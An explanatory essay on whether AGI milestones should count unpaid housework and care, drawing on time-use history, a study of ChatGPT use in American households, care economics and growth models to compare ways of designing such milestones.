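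Her early figures came from diaries that the US Department of Agriculture collected between 1924 and 1932. By 1926, more than 2,000 women had kept a diary for a week, and they averaged slightly over 51 hours of homemaking, according to the USDA National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies*. Most were middle-class women from farms and villages, so they don't represent the whole country.

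Vanek worked from published tables of these diaries. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, compared the original diaries, many of them recovered from the US National Archives, with modern ones. They concluded that, at least for rural women, housework time had fallen, contrary to Vanek's claim.

Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, combined old diary studies of different groups to estimate hours of home production for the whole century. Women aged 18 to 64 did 18 fewer hours a week in 2005 than in 1900, while men did about 13 more. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the average fell by about two and a half hours.

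| Source | Whose time | What it includes | Change in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Women without paid jobs | Housework | None over about 50 years |
| Invention & Technology | Full-time housewives | Housework, shopping and driving | Steady at 50–60, 1910s to 1980 |
| Greenwood and colleagues | Average household | Cooking, laundry and cleaning | From 58 to 18, 1900 to 1975 |
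| Ramey | Women aged 18–64 | Housework, care, shopping and management | Down 18, 1900 to 2005 |
| Ramey | Men aged 18–64 | The same | Up 13, 1900 to 2005 |

Part of the disagreement comes from which tasks are counted. Greenwood and colleagues' figures show a fall of 40 hours, but they cover only cooking, laundry and cleaning, the tasks that appliances affected most. NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008), a summary of Ramey's work, describes a shift from cooking and looking after clothes towards care, shopping and travel. The 40-hour figure also relies on estimates by the economist Stanley Lebergott, which Ramey disputes.

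The result also depends on whose hours are measured. In Invention & Technology's figures, full-time housewives spent 50 to 60 hours a week on housework and women with full-time jobs spent 35. The share of married women in the labour force rose from 25 per cent in 1950 to 50 per cent in 1980. If housewives did 55 hours throughout and employed women did 35, that change alone would cut married women's average from 50 hours to 45. Vanek could then be right that housewives' hours hadn't changed, even though the average woman's had fallen.

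The timing also suggests that appliances weren't the only cause of the decline. Ramey estimates that women's weekly hours fell by about six between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 between 1965 and 2005. But half of American households already had access to a washing machine by 1941, and 70 per cent had a vacuum cleaner by 1960.

### Did appliances free women for paid work?

Greenwood and colleagues argue that household appliances reduced the hours spent on housework. In their model of the economy, each couple decides whether to buy appliances and whether the wife takes a job. Over the twentieth century, appliances get cheaper and women's wages rise relative to men's.

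The model's formula for household production is:

home output = the smaller of (equipment) and (productivity × hours of housework)

Suppose a family once needed 50 hours to produce 10 units of meals and clean clothes, and with appliances it now produces 20 units in 10 hours. Its output per hour has risen tenfold. The family has used part of that gain to double its output and the rest to cut its hours by 80%.

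In the model, women's participation in paid work rises by 51 percentage points. Cheaper appliances alone account for 28 of those points, and higher relative wages alone account for 10. The other 13 come from the two together, because women respond more to better pay once housework takes less time.

However, the main version of the model fixes the output and hours for each technology. Families can't respond by washing more clothes, so the model assumes the fall in hours that Cowan questioned. It also assumes that women do all the housework, which leaves out the 13 hours that men took on. Greenwood and colleagues also ran a version with more flexible choices, in which appliances still explain slightly more than half of the rise.

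Appliances have a smaller role in Invention & Technology. According to that article, most married women took jobs because they needed the money, and appliances made it physically possible to do both kinds of work. This is compatible with part of the model, since higher wages and easier housework could each have increased the other's effect, but it suggests that saving labour at home wouldn't have been enough by itself to bring them into paid work.

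### A falling share of output

The value of household production has changed differently from the hours spent on it. Bridgman reports that household production's share of extended GDP fell substantially between 1965 and 2003, then only slightly, from 18 to 16 per cent, by 2024. Online shopping and smartphones spread during those last two decades, but Bridgman sees no sign of a major change in what households produce. The pandemic had only a modest, temporary effect.

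Household production can fall as a share of total production without people spending fewer hours on housework. Suppose household production stays at 20 while GDP grows from 80 to 105. Household production drops from 20 to 16 per cent of the two combined, though families do as much housework as before.

If families had simply begun paying for services they used to provide themselves, the household share of those services would have fallen sharply. Between 2003 and 2024, households' share of consumer spending on food services, including home cooking, fell only from 71 to 67 per cent, and their share of the category that includes housework fell from 58 to 55 per cent. Bridgman instead points to growth in services that businesses mostly provide, such as health care. The largest drop was in transport, from 82 to 73 per cent, and people have been travelling less since the 1990s.

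### ChatGPT on the home computer

*The Household Impact of Generative AI*, by Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, examines what happened when people began using AI for household tasks. It uses browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The records come from Comscore, a company that rewards people for letting it record which sites they visit and for how long. The main results compare 2022 with 2024 for 42,886 households.

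Blank and his co-authors used an AI model to sort 160,000 websites by their main use. Google and Amazon count as productive, Facebook as leisure and YouTube as mixed. The productive category also includes studying, which isn't unpaid work because it fails the third-person criterion.

By the end of 2024, 16 per cent of households had used ChatGPT on a home computer. Productive browsing grew about 70 per cent more among these households than among others, but this direct comparison is misleading. For example, someone who loses a job might start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without ChatGPT being the reason for the extra time.

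To avoid this problem, the study uses households' browsing habits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as an instrument. The instrument affects whether a household adopts ChatGPT but shouldn't otherwise affect how its browsing changes. A household scores highly if it spent much of its browsing time on sites such as Wikipedia and Quizlet, a study site, where ChatGPT can help with at least four of the five main activities. The study compares households of similar age, income and region, and adjusts for the broad types of site they visited.

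A one-unit increase in the logarithm of this score made a household 1.9 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT. It also raised leisure browsing by 0.029 on a logarithmic scale, or about 3 per cent. If ChatGPT caused all of that increase, its effect on each household that adopted it was:

0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

An increase of 1.5 on this scale means leisure browsing grew to about four and a half times its previous level. Productive browsing, including time on ChatGPT, did not change detectably.

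This approach would fail if the same habits affected later browsing in some other way. For example, a household with a student in 2021 would have visited many study sites, and by 2024 the student might have graduated and had more time for games. Blank and colleagues found no significant difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT's release, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

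The estimates are also very imprecise. Within their margins of error, leisure browsing could have grown by anything from about 10 per cent to more than eighteenfold, and productive browsing could have fallen by roughly 60 per cent or nearly tripled. For low-income households, the central estimate implies that leisure browsing grew more than ninetyfold, which is hard to believe.

### From browsing time to efficiency

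Total browsing more than tripled. If ChatGPT had only made online chores faster, productive browsing should have fallen and leisure browsing should have risen by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. The extra leisure browsing must have replaced something outside the data, such as watching television or using a phone.

Blank and colleagues infer a gain in efficiency from what usually happens when people spend longer online. Using rainy weather, which keeps people indoors, they estimated that when total browsing rises by 1 per cent, productive browsing rises by 0.93 per cent and leisure browsing by 1.37 per cent. Productive browsing therefore normally grows 0.678 times as much as leisure browsing (0.93 ÷ 1.37). The calculation has three steps:

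expected rise in productive browsing = 0.678 × 1.512 = 1.025

gap between expected and actual rise = 1.025 − 0.011 = 1.014

efficiency gain = e^1.014 − 1 ≈ 1.76, or 176 per cent

In the model, the whole gap comes from ChatGPT helping people get more done in the same time. The study's lower figure of 76 per cent is based on the assumption that ChatGPT also made leisure browsing more efficient, by half as much. Under other assumptions in the study, the gain falls to about 1 per cent.

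These percentages are "scaled" gains, so they don't directly measure how much faster people became. In the model, people respond to a faster task partly by doing more of it, so even a large gain in speed changes their time only a little. The scaling multiplies the logarithm of the true gain by a number that reflects this response, about 0.162 in the preferred version. Reversing it gives:

e^(1.014 ÷ 0.162) ≈ 520

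Taken literally, the upper figure means that people did productive tasks about 520 times as fast, and the lower figure about 32 times as fast. But workplace experiments cited in the study found improvements of about 25 to 56 per cent. The most likely cause of the discrepancy is the very large and uncertain estimate for leisure browsing, on which the whole calculation depends.

The study has better evidence about what people used ChatGPT for. In the half-hours when they visited it, 80 per cent of their browsing was productive, 25 percentage points more than among similar people who never used it. Adopting ChatGPT also reduced the share of browsing time spent on search sites by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT probably replaced some searching, but this doesn't show how much time it saved. Much of the use may have been for schoolwork, since coursework sites were unusually common around visits to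 ChatGPT.

SIEPR's *AI's big productivity boost?*, an article from Blank's research institute at Stanford, describes ChatGPT users as having more free time, some of which they spent relaxing with friends. The study's browsing records can't show this because they leave out phone use and everything people do offline, including nearly all housework. In one of the study's examples, getting instructions for fixing a leaking tap takes under two minutes with ChatGPT, compared with 20 to 30 minutes of reading forums and watching videos, but someone still has to do the repair.

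Even if a gain of 176 per cent were real, it wouldn't save much time across all unpaid work. Americans spend about 10 minutes a day on household management, the clearest kind of digital housework. Doing the same tasks that much faster would save six and a half minutes, or 3 per cent of their unpaid hours. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents became good at doing long tasks on their own.

### What an hours test would measure

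A milestone based on hours saved could miss automation that has already happened. In 1964 machines did most of the clothes washing in many homes, but comparing that year with 1925 would have shown no hours saved. The same could happen with a robot that cleans the bathroom every day instead of every week, if the family spends as long supervising it as they once spent cleaning.

An hours test could also count changes that have nothing to do with machines. If it used only women's hours, it would count the work that husbands took over during the twentieth century as automated. It would record a saving when a family ordered more takeaways or let the house get dirtier.

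One solution is to ask how long the work would take without the machine. The answer depends on how much work one assumes. Suppose Mrs Verett used her new equipment to wash and iron three and a half times as much laundry, so that it still took her eight and a half hours:

| Comparison | Hours without the machine | Hours with it | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual time before and after | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
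| The original load, both ways | 8.5 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| The larger load, both ways | 29.8 | 8.5 | 21.3 |

The 6.1-hour figure is the best of the three for a claim about what machines can do, because it comes from a fixed list of tasks and so holds the amount of work constant. The first figure leaves out the automation entirely, and the last is based on 30 hours of laundry by hand that she almost certainly wouldn't have done.

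Actual hours are still the right measure for claims that AI will give parents more free time or let carers take paid jobs. The forecast that automation could save 50 to 60 per cent of unpaid time assumes that families won't respond by cooking or cleaning more. History suggests that some would, so the real saving could be smaller even if the machines worked as well as predicted.

A good test of whether automating household tasks reduces the hours spent on them would give machines to some households at random and compare their time diaries with those of similar households without them. It would need to cover everyone in the home and any paid help, so that work passed from one person to another wasn't mistaken for automation. It would also need to count the meals cooked and loads washed, which time diaries don't record.

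## Should AGI milestones include unpaid work?

Whether an AGI milestone should include unpaid work depends on what the milestone is for. Unpaid work makes up about half the hours that Americans work, so anyone who claims that AI can do most human work should count it. People trying to predict layoffs or spot a dangerous AI system can reasonably leave it out, provided they say so.

Few people have argued directly about whether AGI milestones should include unpaid work. Some of the arguments below come from writing about AI, while others come from the older debate over GDP and apply to AI only by analogy.

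### Arguments for counting it

The simplest argument for including unpaid work is that a task should count whether or not someone is paid to do it. The argument comes from the debate over GDP, where Pigou gave the example of a housekeeper who marries her employer and does the same cooking without a wage. It is stronger for AI than for GDP, because GDP is a sum of money, whereas a measure of what machines can do needs only a list of tasks.

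Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that defining AGI by "economically valuable work" assumes that other kinds of work are less valuable. They regard this as a value judgement that companies tend to present as a technical matter.

The best argument for distinguishing paid from unpaid work is that payment affects who gains and who loses from automation. A hired cleaner replaced by a robot loses her wages, while a householder who no longer has to do his own cleaning gains a free evening. A milestone that warns of job losses should treat these two cases differently, even though the robot does the same thing in both. The argument doesn't apply to a milestone that describes what machines can do.

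Another argument, found in writing about AI, starts from the word "general", which suggests the full range of human work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the definitions used by AI companies and raises the question of which tasks count if AI doesn't have to do all of them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

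Some AGI milestones do include physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine enters an average American home and makes coffee, a form of unpaid household work. Some later definitions of AGI included his test.

However, the "general" in AGI describes intelligence, not the range of work a system can do. A woman who is paralysed can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, but she still has general intelligence. The word is also a weak reason for counting unpaid hours in particular. Nearly every household task is also done by someone for pay, as coffee is made in cafés, so a milestone that covered every paid job would already include those tasks, though it would give them too little weight.

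#### Work done mostly by women

Marilyn Waring, a former New Zealand member of parliament, has long argued that leaving out unpaid work makes women's work invisible. In the WHO Council on the Economics of Health for All's *Time-use data can clarify crucial inputs to Health for All* (2022), she describes a survey in rural Punjab, India. Employment surveys had missed much of what women did there, such as caring for livestock and cooking for farm labourers. Counting these activities raised the share of women who worked from 30.5 to 86.2 per cent.

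Omitting unpaid work can also hide changes in living standards. Gautham and Folbre found that the gap in market income between high-income and low-income American households grew by 40 per cent between 1965 and 2018, but by 66 per cent when they included the value of unpaid work. Low-income households' market income rose by 29 per cent, while their income including unpaid work fell slightly. A measure of AI that covered only paid work could likewise show rapid progress while the daily work of family carers hardly changed.

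These arguments are about GDP and household income. *The future(s) of unpaid work* makes the closest equivalent argument about AI. It objects that the debate over the future of work has covered only paid jobs, although societies depend just as much on work at home. Lehdonvirta and colleagues ask whether robots that take our jobs will "at least also take out the trash for us". The paper is about forecasts of automation, but the same objection applies to milestones. The objection matters more in some countries than others. Working-age men in Japan do 18 per cent as much domestic work as women, compared with 56 per cent in the UK.

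One reply is that time-use surveys can make this work visible without AI milestones. Waring herself complains that data on unpaid work have been available for over 50 years without affecting economic policy, and another statistic about AI might not affect it either. A milestone would also be an odd way to recognize care, since it would list care as something for machines to take over.

In *The Expendables*, the economist Nancy Folbre (2026) asks whom AI will free from work and at whose expense. She argues that if people matter only because their work makes a profit, the people AI displaces will look like a surplus population. Her goals are broader: she wants society to count care as work and to share the gains from automation widely. Neither requires a particular definition of AGI. Concern for women's work is therefore a good reason to publish a figure for unpaid work, but a weaker reason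 to merge it with the figure for paid work.

#### Countries that buy their care

A measure limited to paid work also depends on how much of its care a country pays for. Suppose people in each of two countries do 40 hours of office work for every 60 hours of childcare, and AI can do all of the office work but none of the childcare.

| | Paid hours | Paid hours AI can do | Coverage of paid work | Coverage of all work |
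|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents mind their own children | 40 | 40 | 100% | 40% |
| Parents pay for childcare | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |

Two countries can have people and machines doing the same things but differ in whether families pay for childcare. If AI can't do childcare, a measure that counts only paid work could show that AI can do most work in the country where families provide childcare unpaid, but not in the other. If those families began paying for childcare, the share of work AI can do would fall even though the technology hadn't changed. Counting unpaid work too mostly avoids this problem. Moving childcare into nurseries would still change AI's share, because a nursery worker looks after several children at once and the total hours of work would fall.

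This argument also comes from the GDP debate. Its critics could answer that the difference between the two countries is real. The second has many childcare jobs that AI can't take, and a government worried about unemployment would want to know that. The paid figure is better for that purpose, but misleading for comparing what AI can do.

### Arguments for leaving it out

Many people want an AGI milestone to warn of something, such as falling wages or dangerous AI, and either could arrive without AI doing any housework. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a blog post, compares AI with the word processor, which transformed offices without doing everything that office workers did in the 1960s. An AI system that could do enough intellectual tasks might make it uneconomic to hire people for them, even if it couldn't do everything people can.

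The case for leaving out unpaid work is even clearer for milestones meant to track danger. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) considers an AI system that designs tiny robots capable of wiping out life. The system would have to do this only once, so its cost and its skill at other tasks wouldn't matter. Similarly, an AI system that greatly sped up the design of new AI systems would be important even if it couldn't do unpaid care work.

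These points are true, but they support naming a milestone after the effect it is meant to predict. They don't justify measuring paid work and calling the result "most human work". A government worried about biological weapons, for example, should test AI's ability to make them, because the share of work AI can do, whether paid or total, is a poor guide to that danger.

Aguilera Briones (2026) sets out the case for and against economic definitions of AGI in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Their best defence is that they measure what happens to work, which society cares about. Their weakness is that "economic value is not a cognitive property". A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching her abilities, and it can match people at things for which no labour market exists. Much of what parents do is close to having no labour market. A machine that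 could calm a frightened toddler would be a remarkable advance, but most of the hours it saved would not show up in anyone's wages.

#### The missing prices

The next objection is that unpaid work has no observed price, so including it adds guesswork to the measure. Economists have raised the same objection to counting it in GDP for a century. Choosing a wage to value unpaid work is difficult, but this matters less for AGI milestones than it first appears to.

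Official GDP statistics already include things that nobody sells, such as the housing that owner-occupiers provide for themselves. The AI benchmark GDPval also estimates prices, using typical wages to value its tasks much as the replacement cost method values housework.

Waring calls market estimates of unpaid work "inherently problematic", partly because they use wages that reflect women's low pay. She would use hours instead of prices, since everyone has the same 24 in a day and hours don't depend on the value of a currency. Measuring AI automation in hours would meet her objection, but it would count an hour of surgery the same as an hour of sweeping, which some people will find as hard to accept as an estimated wage.

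#### A test of robotics?

One argument against including unpaid work is that it is mostly physical, so counting it could turn a test of intelligence into a test of robotics. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition of AGI because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors" (a robot's motors and cameras). They leave economic measures to other researchers.

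Software alone can't do physical housework. That is a good reason to exclude such work from a definition of AGI based on mental abilities, but a bad one if the definition is based on work, because roughly half of paid work is beyond software too. Anyone who excludes home cooking on these grounds would also have to exclude the work of plumbers, nurses and restaurant cooks.

Household tasks also test a robot's memory and planning, as well as its hardware. The robots in the BEHAVIOR Challenge are simulated, so mechanical wear is not a factor, but they must still keep track of what they have already done. The best system fails on about half its runs.

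Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that leaving out physical tasks is a choice about which tasks matter, and that this choice influences what companies build. They find it puzzling that Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI exclude such tasks, which are no harder to test than others; it is easy, for example, to check whether a robot has made a cup of coffee.

### Care that only one person can give

Care needs to be considered separately because its result can depend on who gives it, and because the caregiver may value the time for its own sake. Only the first reason affects whether care counts as work.

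The economist Juster and his colleagues used the term "process benefits" for what people get out of an activity while doing it, as distinct from the benefits of what it produces. *National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2009) explains that someone can enjoy or hate painting a house regardless of how pleased they are with the freshly painted walls.

Process benefits can't be delegated. For example, a babysitter can play with a man's daughter but can't enjoy the game for him. His time with her still meets the third-person criterion because a babysitter could keep her safe and amused. Similarly, a violinist's hours in an orchestra count as work even if she loves playing.

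It would also be hard to use enjoyment to decide what counts, because people's ratings depend on how researchers ask. When Krueger and colleagues asked 252 women how much they liked 13 activities in general, childcare came second, behind relaxing at home. In another study, where women rated how much they had enjoyed what they did the day before, childcare came ninth, just below cooking and just above housework. Parents asked a general question may describe how they think they ought to feel.

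In a later phone survey of nearly 4,000 people, happiness during childcare averaged 4.59 on a scale from 0 to 6, well above 3.77 for housework. In the earlier diary study, the two were almost equal, at 4.06 and 4.10. That study included only women, which may explain part of the difference.

#### Does it have to be her father?

A more serious problem is that the value of care may depend on who provides it. Folbre (2014) argues in *Who Cares?* that the quality of care depends on emotional engagement and personal connection. If so, a strict reading of the third-person criterion might exclude a lot of care, because it requires that a hired person be able to provide an equally useful service.

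But paid carers also become attached to the people they look after. Folbre quotes one who said of her clients, "I love them. That's all, you can't help it." So care can be delegated even when it requires warmth and attention. The criterion excludes only care that has to come from one particular person, such as a game that a four-year-old wants to play only with her father.

The girl who wants her father is also an exception to an argument about the "human touch" in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), which suggests that enough computing power could make up for whatever a machine lacks. Restrepo thinks few people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a machine that matched the best therapists in the world, knew them perfectly and was always available. That may be right about therapy, where the patient wants to get better, but the girl wants a particular person. A human babysitter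 can't replace him either, so the problem isn't a shortcoming of machines.

Some feminists have objected to calling these activities work. Himmelweit (1995), in *The discovery of "unpaid work"*, argues that the label is modelled on paid factory labour and leaves out the caring and self-fulfilling sides of life at home. Folbre replies to a similar view that if care isn't really work, it can seem as though nobody could exploit the people who do it. The two positions are compatible if "work" refers only to the part of these activities that someone else could do. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the related point that parenting and friendship can remain valuable even when machines imitate some of what they produce.

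#### How many hours are at stake

Only a small part of the total time is spent on work that depends on a particular person doing it. Play, children's events, reading, talking and homework help take about eight minutes of the average American's day. Not all of this requires a parent, so eight minutes is a rough upper limit for childcare that does, counting only time when childcare is the main activity. The figure leaves out the company people give elderly relatives, which the diaries often record as leisure.

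| What a measure leaves out | Time a day | Share of unpaid hours removed | Unpaid share of all remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 51% |
| Play, children's events, reading, talking and homework | 8 minutes | 4% | 50% |
| All direct care, without travel | 31 minutes | 15% | 47% |

Even if the eight minutes still counted towards total unpaid work and machines could never take them over, AI could do up to 96 per cent of the total. Including them is therefore unlikely to change whether a claim about "most" work is true.

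If a measure counts secondary care (being responsible for someone while doing something else) at full weight, care rises to about 40 per cent of unpaid time. But secondary care is often the easiest care to delegate, since a parent who wants to go out can hire a babysitter to sit in the next room. A measure could include these hours and list separately the few that require a particular person.

### Would growth need housework automated?

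Some people use AGI milestones to predict when economic growth will speed up. Whether such a milestone should include unpaid work depends on whether people doing housework and care by hand would hold growth back.

Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with computers, given enough computing power. His model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning that output can't grow without limit unless the amount of this work does too, or an extra unit of it becomes limitlessly valuable. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy keeps growing, without its value rising without limit.

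Two simple formulas show the difference. In the first, cooking is a bottleneck, and in the second it is supplementary:

output = √(office work × cooking)

output = office work + cooking

If office work and cooking each start at one unit, and AI multiplies office work by 100 while cooking stays the same, output under the first formula rises only from 1 to 10, and a little extra cooking becomes worth ten times as much as before. Under the second formula, output rises from 2 to 101, and the value of extra cooking doesn't change.

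Restrepo proves that an economy with AGI and ever more computing power eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. He suggests that "feeding and sheltering people" may be bottleneck work and gives hospitality as an example of supplementary work. He doesn't discuss unpaid work, so applying the distinction to homes extends his argument.

Cooking dinner at home could belong to either group. Ready meals and restaurants also feed people, so an economy could keep everyone fed without home kitchens. People also don't eat a hundred times as many meals when they become a hundred times richer. Work is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense only if it needs to grow, so work that is essential to life may not be one.

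The historical record doesn't settle whether household work is a bottleneck. Household production's share of American extended GDP has fallen only slightly since 2003, so its value has risen almost as fast as the rest of the economy, as one would expect of a bottleneck. But the estimates value unpaid work at a household worker's wage, which tends to rise when other jobs pay better. In Restrepo's model, wages eventually stop rising with output, because nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to do the same work with computers.

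In *What Care Produces*, Folbre argues that care produces human capabilities, such as the health and skills of the next generation. Raising children is a bottleneck today because the economy couldn't keep growing without these capabilities. In Restrepo's model, growth eventually comes from computing power and can continue even if the population shrinks. Children would still need just as much care, but raising them would no longer be essential to growth.

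On this reading, growth after AGI probably wouldn't require machines to take over most unpaid work, so a milestone for growth can leave it out. That isn't evidence of how much the work matters to people, and it is only weak evidence of what machines can do. Restrepo points out that an economy may leave tasks to people even when machines could do them, because it has better uses for its computers.

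*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to allow for physical tasks that need far more computing power than mental ones. If paid physical tasks are bottlenecks, people could go on doing them for a very long time, and wages would keep a share of national income. The paper estimates that handling objects and moving around take 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, compared with a total of 10^11 to 10^13 for reasoning tasks.

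These estimates are rough, and the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. The system that came second in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge runs on a single large graphics processor, which suggests that household robots may need only the low end of the range. Still, anyone predicting growth should probably track paid work, such as construction and power-station repairs, before household tasks such as laundry.

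### Four ways to design a milestone

The table compares four designs. The middle column uses the earlier example, in which AI can do 60 per cent of paid work and 10 per cent of unpaid work.

| Design | What it would report | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work only, stated openly | 60 per cent of paid work | Predicting effects on jobs and wages |
| Two coverage figures side by side | 60 per cent of paid work, 10 per cent of unpaid work | Informing the public and comparing countries |
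| One combined figure with fixed weights | 35 per cent of all work, by hours | Deciding whether AI can do "most human work" |
| Separate cognitive and physical thresholds | A result for each kind of task | Testing intelligence and finding what is holding automation back |

Measuring only paid work is easiest because the data already exist. Some researchers state this limit openly. *What will remain for people to do* defines AGI as machines that can do "all economically useful tasks" better than people, then states that its question is which types of paid work would remain. Adding the word "paid" to a headline would fix most of what is misleading about this design, but the figure would still change when families start or stop buying care.

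Two figures side by side would solve that problem, because a reader could see work moving from one to the other. National accountants already do something similar. Landefeld, Fraumeni and Vojtech built an American account that treats households as producers and sits alongside GDP without changing it. The IMF's *Session 2 Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) lists unpaid work among the "beyond GDP" topics that the updated statistics can help people understand. Aguilera Briones similarly gives each definition of AGI a profile of separate ratings and does not combine them into a single score.

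Separate figures for paid and unpaid work don't give a single yes or no on whether AI has reached a milestone. A contract or law that takes effect when AI can do "most work" needs one number, which requires a weight for unpaid work, preferably fixed in a base year. Hours are probably the better unit for a claim about human work in general, since they don't require estimated wages, while money suits a claim about economic value. The choice of unit can determine whether the threshold is met, so whoever writes the threshold should publish the figure in both units.

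Separate thresholds for cognitive and physical work also have a precedent. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI as AI that can do all cognitive tasks at human level, and adds physical tasks in an extension of its model. Separating the two answers the complaint about robotics while acknowledging physical work. But a physical threshold based on paid jobs would still leave out unpaid work, such as the hours that families spend cleaning.

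Dividing both paid and unpaid work into cognitive and physical tasks would give four figures. Household budgeting would count as unpaid cognitive work, and scrubbing the bath as unpaid physical work. Four is too many for a headline, but the figures would show whether AI was advancing only in paid work or also in unpaid work at home. Researchers could calculate them from existing time-use surveys and lists of job tasks, but they would still have to judge which tasks AI can do in an ordinary house.

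Whoever chooses the design gains some power over the result. Aguilera Briones points out that defining AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, which can move share prices and trigger regulation. OpenAI and Microsoft once had opposing interests in how to interpret "most economically valuable work". Where money or legal duties depend on a milestone, the parties should agree on the tasks and their weights before anyone knows which side those choices will favour.
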